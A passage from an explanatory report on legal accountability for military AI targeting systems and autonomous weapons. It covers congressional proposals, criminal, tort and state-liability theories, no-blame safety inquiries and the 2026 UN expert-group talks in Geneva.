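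Hegseth also plans an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring together the military's scattered drone programs. The Pentagon intends to choose the command's first permanent commander by 7 January 2027 and have the command partly working by that October, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). Putting one senior officer in charge of many of these systems could make it easier to find out who accepted a risk. But the officer's mission would be to build and use unmanned weapons rapidly, and the 2023 directive gives the new command no specific duties because it was written before the command existed.

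The armed forces have reportedly also revised their joint targeting doctrine to anticipate actions that AI initiates. That doctrine guides the staff who choose and check targets, so it could affect programs like Maven more than the directive does. If the revision lets software start steps that people used to start, commanders will need to know which steps those are, because they cannot exercise judgment over an action they don't know the software has taken.

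### The rules proposed in Congress

The Senate Armed Services Committee approved its own rules on 10 June as part of the annual defense bill. Liang reports that the rules largely follow a bill by two Democrats, Chris Coons and Jack Reed, and that the committee's Republican majority accepted them. The committee also urged the Pentagon to make the most of autonomous weapons.

The committee's text would write the existing senior reviews into law. It keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but adds practical requirements. Operators must be able to supervise a system, stop it and take manual control, and they must receive enough data to monitor it. The system must also record the data and logic it used to select targets. Those records could help establish whether a contradictory reading was on the commander's screen or was somewhere no one could have found it in time.

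The text would also create a repository of failures, unintended behavior and near misses. This would fill one of the directive's larger gaps, because commanders could learn from another unit's error without waiting for a disciplinary case to end. For example, the crews in Kuwait might have learned about the ghost tracks that one Patriot battery saw in Jordan. The repository's usefulness would depend on who could read it and whether officers trusted that reporting a near miss would not end their careers.

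The rules would also cover some decision-support software. According to NOTUS, they would forbid the military from using AI to plan attacks without incorporating appropriate levels of human judgment, but they do not specify what that judgment would involve. They would require the Pentagon to report incidents involving autonomous weapons and share details of its safety tests with Congress. The testing office that the Pentagon wants to cut by two-thirds would have to judge whether weapons meet the new standards.

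Horowitz told NOTUS that he is not very worried about changes to the directive, because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons. He is probably right that no commander wants a weapon that attacks the wrong things, but the Patriot's developers presumably wanted a reliable weapon too, and they left known faults uncorrected for years. He also thinks it would be useful for Congress to write into law that humans have the central role in decisions about force. A law would have an advantage over a directive, which a defense secretary can rewrite without a vote.

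The House's much less specific version of the bill tells the Pentagon to consider many of the same issues when it updates the directive, but leaves it more of the decisions. The House passed that version 216 to 212 on 22 July, according to the watchdog group POGO. In the Senate, a motion to take up the committee's bill failed 50 to 46. POGO said in September that negotiators from the two chambers could still use the committee's text when they write the final bill. Congress had not finished that bill in early December, so none of the committee's rules were yet law.

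## Proposals to spread or strengthen responsibility

Directive 3000.09 spreads duties across a dozen offices, but it leaves open who should be punished and who should pay compensation when a careful commander's system kills the wrong people. Some lawyers have proposed making commanders easier to convict. Others would shift liability to the officials who bought the system, the company that built it or the state that used it. Another proposal is to hold inquiries that punish nobody, so that witnesses have less reason to hide what went wrong.

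### Convicting commanders without proof of fault

Strict criminal liability is the simplest proposal. Prosecutors would only have to prove that a commander used an AI system and that it caused an unlawful attack, without showing intent, knowledge, recklessness or even negligence. The penalty could be prison for a war crime. The commander with 1,000 nominations a day could no longer argue in defense that each target was 98% likely to be lawful.

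Paul Williams and Ryan Westlake, who favour this approach, would extend responsibility beyond the commander. As Scharf and Bazzy describe their argument, taking part in a collective system such as an AI-assisted military network should be enough to make a person guilty, whatever they intended. Their precedent is joint criminal enterprise, a doctrine the ICTY used for people who commit crimes as a group. Its broadest form also makes members of the group responsible for crimes outside their plan that were a natural and foreseeable result of it.

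Scharf and Bazzy reply that this is not strict liability, because the extra crimes must still be foreseeable. The precedent is also weak, since the Rome Statute omits the doctrine's broadest form, the ICC has never applied it, and the tribunal that tried Khmer Rouge leaders in Cambodia held that it was not part of international law in 1975. The doctrine also requires a shared criminal plan, which staff fighting a lawful campaign do not have.

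The main objection is that strict liability punishes people who did nothing wrong. The colonel who approved 35 strikes in a month with a 2% error rate would have had about a 51% chance of committing a war crime, even with all her checks. A supporter could answer that nobody should use a weapon that exposes a careful officer to such a risk. But if the rule covered only AI, she could avoid liability under it by going back to analysts who get 5% of targets wrong. She would then be safer from prosecution, but the expected number of wrongful strikes would rise from 0.7 to 1.75 a month.

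Applying the rule to every weapon would remove that perverse incentive, but it would turn many honest battlefield mistakes into war crimes. States would also have to negotiate a new treaty and amend the Rome Statute. Scharf and Bazzy report that some experts fear reopening the law of armed conflict could weaken the Geneva Conventions.

### Treating the program as a subordinate

Scharf and Bazzy want judges to adapt command responsibility instead. They wrote mainly about decision-support systems such as Lavender. They would treat the program as a "digital subordinate" that its human superiors must train and watch, and they would require those superiors to respond when it goes wrong. This would change almost every element a prosecutor must prove.

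| Element | Command responsibility now | With a digital subordinate |
|---|---|---|
| Subordinate | A person under the superior's effective control | A program, with several possible superiors, including its developers and buyers |
| Underlying crime | A crime by that person, including the guilty mind on Spadaro's reading | In effect, the unlawful attack alone, since a program has no mind |
| Knowledge | The military commander knew or should have known of the crime | The superior should have known that the program would cause unlawful attacks |
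| Duty to prevent | Train, supervise and stop the troops | Test and update the program, monitor it and be able to halt it |
| Duty to punish | Discipline the offender or refer the case | Examine the program's records and discipline the people at fault |

The second row matters most. In the earlier example, a lieutenant honestly mistook a truck full of families for an ammunition truck, and her innocence protected the colonel above her. If the program is the subordinate, a court can ignore the lieutenant's state of mind and ask whether the colonel should have known that the program confused the two. A conviction would carry the same penalties as any other under command responsibility, including prison.

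Spadaro's comparison with a howitzer is still an obstacle to treating software as a subordinate. Scharf and Bazzy answer that, unlike a gun, a targeting program shapes decisions inside the chain of command. That is a fair point about Lavender, which does some of the work of an intelligence analyst, but a program can't commit a crime as an analyst can. The Rome Statute also forbids judges to extend the definition of a crime by analogy, and defence lawyers would argue that calling software a subordinate does much the same.

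Extending command responsibility to developers and procurement officers would be even harder. They rarely have effective control, which usually means the power to stop a particular strike. Many are also civilians, to whom the Rome Statute's "should have known" test does not apply. A legislature could avoid these problems by creating an offence of carelessly supervising a targeting system, which would not require the law to treat the system as a soldier.

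Scharf and Bazzy also propose treating some people who are not superiors as accessories. In 2014 the ICC convicted Germain Katanga, a Congolese militia leader, as an accessory to an attack on the village of Bogoro. He had supplied weapons and support to the attackers but had not carried out the crimes himself. On their view, anyone who knowingly deploys a system with known or foreseeable risks could similarly be an accessory, with the program as a "digital co-perpetrator".

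The comparison is strained. Katanga was guilty because he knew the group he was helping intended to commit crimes. A program has no intentions, and an officer who uses one usually expects it to find fighters. The theory fits much better when the people using the program mean to attack civilians, but prosecutors could already charge their helpers in that case.

### Judging the commander's care and the buyer's tests

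Roff proposed judging commanders by whether they acted reasonably and holding weapons reviewers accountable for their diligence. In *AI Enabled Weapons*, she and the law professor Chris Jenks extend the idea to criminal law, arguing that if violations by an approved weapon were objectively foreseeable, the acquisition officials should face criminal liability and the commander should not.

To give "reasonable" a clear meaning, the proposal would have armies train officers in the circumstances and environments in which they may use a system, and the level of risk they may accept. The training would have to be common enough for other commanders to judge whether a colleague had acted sensibly. Judging officers this way is better than asking whether they should have predicted the one wrong recommendation in fifty.

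But the quality of a standard set by colleagues depends on their habits. If everyone at a headquarters spends 20 seconds on each name, an officer who does the same may look reasonable. Instructors would have to set the standard before a war, using exercises with planted errors, so that officers in a hurry could not redefine it.

The "objectively foreseeable" standard also needs a limit. If knowing a program's error rate were enough for guilt, officials could not approve any imperfect weapon, even one that makes fewer mistakes than the people it replaces. A workable rule would cover officials who hid or ignored a fault, skipped a test that competent reviewers would have run, or approved an error rate that no reasonable reviewer would accept.

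Even then, prosecutors may struggle to find one responsible official among the many people who signed. Scharf and Bazzy cite this as the "problem of many hands", in which no one has contributed enough to take the blame. Armies could reduce the problem by having each reviewer vouch for specific facts, such as test results or the operators' training. An official who recorded the remaining risks honestly would have a good defence, and so would a commander who relied on that record.

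### Suing the developer

Victims could sue the company that made the AI system instead of waiting for a prosecutor. The legal blog Rethinking SLIC points out that liability in tort, the branch of law that compensates people for wrongful harm, requires no criminal state of mind. A claimant might show that programmers were negligent or, in some countries, that the product was defective even if its makers were careful. A company found liable would pay damages, and companies with poor safety records might also pay higher insurance premiums.

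American courts make claims against weapons manufacturers very difficult. Human Rights Watch (2015) listed immunity for military manufacturers and loopholes in product liability law among the obstacles. The leading case on that immunity, Boyle v. United Technologies (1988), concerned a Marine helicopter pilot who drowned after a crash because he could not get out through the escape hatch. The Supreme Court ruled that a contractor is not liable for a design defect in military equipment if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor had warned of dangers that it knew about and the government did not.

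The last condition is useful for AI, because a company that conceals its program's true error rate should lose this defence. But the families of foreigners killed in combat face a further obstacle. Relatives of people killed on Iran Air Flight 655 sued the U.S. government and companies that had helped build the Aegis system. In 1992 a federal appeals court dismissed all the claims, reasoning that nobody owes a duty of reasonable care in combat to the people against whom a military directs force.

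Contractors argue that an army may use their product in places and ways they never tested. That is a good reason to excuse them for the army's choices, but not for a false accuracy figure or a fault they failed to report. A legislature could keep contractors' general immunity and make an exception for those two failures. Contractors would then have much more reason to disclose bad results, since disclosure would protect them.

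### Making the state pay

The International Law Commission, the UN body that drafts statements of international law, set out the general rules of state responsibility in 2001. Alternatives Humanitaires (2026) explains that under these rules a state is responsible when it breaches an international obligation. Claimants do not need to prove that the state had a guilty mind unless the obligation requires one. The usual remedies are compensation, restoring what was lost where possible, and an acknowledgement of the wrong.

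Magdalena Pacholska thinks AI changes little here, because a commander's decision to use a weapon already counts as the state's own act. *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction* (Pacholska, 2022) tests this with an example of an army base guarded by an automated weapon. Villagers flee an attack after dark, carrying machetes for protection. The system marks them as a threat, and they do not heed its warnings. In one version, sentries confirm that the group looks hostile and the commander authorises the shooting. In the other, a fully autonomous system fires by itself.

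In the first version, the commander may have taken every feasible precaution, and lawyers disagree about whether the state has still broken the rule against attacking civilians. Some think the rule is objective, so a mistaken attack breaches it however careful the attacker was. Others argue that "directing" an attack at civilians implies some intent, and Pacholska finds modest support for this view in the case law, including a 2005 award of the Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission. If this second view is right, the state owes nothing for a careful mistake, and the families are no better off than in the criminal courts.

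The second version raises the question of whose act the shooting was. Pacholska suggests treating future systems that can change their own operating rules as agents of the state, so that their conduct is attributed to the state much as a soldier's is. A government could then no longer use the excuse that the machine acted alone, but the proposal would not settle whether the mistake was unlawful.

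Compensation is also hard to collect, because the victims' government usually has to bring the claim and foreign courts generally grant states immunity for what their armed forces do in war. Governments often pay without admitting liability, as the United States did in 1996, when it agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of Iranians killed on Flight 655. Pacholska notes that states make such payments after both lawful and plainly unlawful attacks, so a payment does not establish whether an attack was lawful.

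In her 2022 article *War Torts*, Crootof points out that nobody is liable for lawful but unintended harm to civilians, however many people it affects. She proposes an international "war torts" regime under which states would pay for the civilian harm they cause, whether or not the attack was lawful and without proof that anyone was at fault. In an earlier article, also called *War Torts*, she compares this with the Industrial Revolution, when machines injured people whom nobody had meant to hurt and tort law developed in response.

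The payments could also lead armies to choose targets more carefully. If each wrongful strike cost the government $500,000, the headquarters that makes 20 a day would cost it $10 million a day. The two-minute video check that would catch half of those errors needs five analysts and would save $5 million a day, so the government would have a financial reason to hire them.

Critics worry that a rich state would pay and continue as before. Human Rights Watch also objected to no-fault compensation, arguing that money alone does not assign responsibility or recognise that someone wronged the victims. Both objections are sound if payment replaces prosecution. But Crootof wants war torts to exist alongside war crimes, so a commander who aimed at civilians could still go to prison while the state paid the families.

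A more practical difficulty is that the governments most likely to owe money would have to agree to the scheme. *Who Is to Blame for the Doings of the Death Machine?* (Oxford Political Review, 2026) cites the Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission as a precedent because it dealt with harm from landmines, which also kill without a person choosing the victim. But Eritrea and Ethiopia created that commission in the agreement that ended their war, and each had claims against the other. A powerful state fighting far from home has much less to gain from such an agreement.

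### Inquiries that cannot punish witnesses

Responsible Statecraft, an American foreign-policy magazine, has called for independent investigations of military AI incidents, modeled on those in civil aviation and with a binding right of access to the evidence. Under the rules of the International Civil Aviation Organization, investigators examine crashes only to prevent future ones, and other authorities decide separately about blame. The rules also restrict the use of cockpit recordings and witness statements for other purposes.

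The U.S. military already separates safety investigations from disciplinary ones after aircraft accidents. It can run a safety investigation in which it promises witnesses not to use their statements to discipline them. A separate legal investigation gathers its own evidence for discipline and lawsuits. An officer can still lose her career, but not for telling the safety investigators that she had stopped reading the warnings.

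There is decent evidence that people report more when they are protected from punishment. In 2001 Denmark passed a law that made reports from pilots and air traffic controllers confidential and largely protected those who filed them from punishment. Reports from controllers rose from about 15 a year to several hundred in the first year. In the United States, NASA runs a reporting system for the aviation regulator, which usually waives penalties for unintentional violations that pilots report within ten days. The system has received more than a million reports since 1976.

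The evidence that this makes flying safer is weaker. Engineers need to know about a fault to fix it, but aircraft, training and air traffic control all improved over the same decades, so nobody can say how much of the fall in accidents came from better reporting. Pilots also have a personal reason to report hazards because they are aboard the aircraft, whereas an officer who approves a strike from a distant headquarters does not share the danger.

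After the John S. McCain collision, the NTSB, whose reports claimants cannot use as evidence in a damages suit, put more weight on the Navy's poor oversight than the Navy's first report did. This fits the idea that investigators outside the disciplinary system look further up the chain of command, but the NTSB's independence from the Navy could equally explain the difference.

Victims' families may see protected testimony as an amnesty. The usual reply is that only the statement is protected, and prosecutors can still use other evidence to charge an officer with deliberate or reckless conduct. But if a program's logs are missing, the only proof of recklessness may be the officer's protected statement to the safety inquiry.

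The best argument for such inquiries in wartime is that they can be quick. After the Minab strike, a safety team could have warned other commanders about the outdated entries within days, without waiting for the main investigation to end.

### What states agreed in Geneva

Governments have discussed these weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as mines and incendiary devices. A group of experts from member states decides by consensus, so any one government can block proposed wording. In 2023 the treaty's members asked the group to draft elements of a possible agreement without deciding whether the agreement would be binding, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

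The expert group on lethal autonomous weapons (GGE on LAWS) agreed on the general principles of responsibility fairly early. Its 2022 report, which Pacholska quotes, affirmed that a state is responsible for its internationally wrongful acts, including those that may involve these weapons. By December 2025 the group's working draft, the *Rolling text* (2025), had a whole section on responsibility. Under it, states and individuals would remain responsible for their decisions throughout a weapon's life, because nobody can transfer responsibility to a machine. States would have to ensure individual accountability through a responsible chain of human command, and to investigate incidents that may have broken the law.

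Other parts of the draft concerned foreseeability. One paragraph would prohibit using a weapon if its effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law requires. Under another, states would ensure that a weapon cannot significantly change its own mission parameters, including by learning during an attack, without human intervention. That would address much of the problem in Jenks's example of the weapon that adds to its own target library. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots welcomed the section on responsibility, but argued in its *Statement on Box V* (2026) that accountability is possible only with meaningful human control.

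None of this would introduce strict criminal liability, digital subordinates or war torts. Even so, some governments objected at the final session, held from 31 August to 4 September, according to the partial transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Russia wanted to delete the paragraph on investigations, which it considered interference in states' internal affairs. Pakistan replied that the paragraph left each state free to design its own procedure, and that investigators could not work unless engineers made the systems traceable and explainable. The United States opposed the prohibition on weapons with unpredictable effects because it believed existing rules already covered them.

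The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September. The Hague Insider's *Consensus in Geneva* (2026) counted 128 countries and noted that the report is not binding. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the final text did not fully reflect the progress made but was enough to begin negotiating a treaty.

The report covers systems that can identify, select and engage a target "without intervention by a human being operating the system". That seems to exclude a program like Lavender when an officer approves each strike, but the boundary is not entirely clear. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), by the lawyer Aurel Sari, points out that the final wording covers any "combination" of weapons and technology "operating together", whereas earlier drafts required the parts to be functionally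 integrated. Read literally, that wording could include sensors and analytical software that might feed an autonomous weapon, and some states would then have to review the legality of those too.

At the treaty's review conference, governments did not agree to start negotiating a binding protocol. They decided on 20 November to let the expert group continue drafting until 2028 and recommend whether the result should be legally binding, according to the Japanese news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun. Midway through the conference, campaigners counted 98 states in favour of a binding treaty (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*), but decisions require consensus, so a single state can block one.

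### One strike under four proposals

A program marks a bakery as a weapons workshop because the building gives off heat at night and vans arrive before dawn. A colonel follows the operators' guide, finds a second source that places a fighter's phone there, and approves a strike that kills nine people. Two years earlier, a testing official had seen the program mistake bakeries for workshops in six of 40 trials. He approved the program anyway and left the result out of the guide.

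| Proposal | The colonel | The testing official | The state | If the tests had revealed no fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict criminal liability | Guilty despite her care, and may go to prison | Not guilty, unless the rule also covers suppliers of the program | No new liability | The colonel is still guilty |
| Digital subordinate | Probably not guilty, as she had no reason to know of the fault | Possibly guilty, if a court accepts that he controlled the program | No new liability | Probably nobody is guilty |
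| Reasonability and acquisition accountability | Not guilty if other trained commanders would have approved the strike | Guilty if the attack was unlawful and the error foreseeable | No new liability | Nobody is guilty if the tests were competent |
| War torts | No personal liability | No personal liability | Pays the families | The state still pays |

Strict liability gives the worst result here because it convicts the person who knew least and may miss the one who hid the fault. Acquisition accountability fits the official's conduct best, but if an honest and reasonable mistake does not break the law of armed conflict, there may be no violation to prosecute the official for. Lawmakers could solve this by making it a crime to conceal a serious test result, even if no one later dies.

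The last column describes the harder case, an error that honest testers and a careful colonel all missed. War torts is the only one of the four proposals that gives the families something without convicting an innocent officer. It could work alongside acquisition accountability, because paying the families does not prevent a prosecutor from charging the official.

Neither would help the next headquarters learn that the program cannot recognise a bakery. In a protected inquiry, the official might admit within days that he left the six trials out of the guide. A prosecutor could not use his admission and would have to prove the case from the test records, but engineers could warn every unit using the program.
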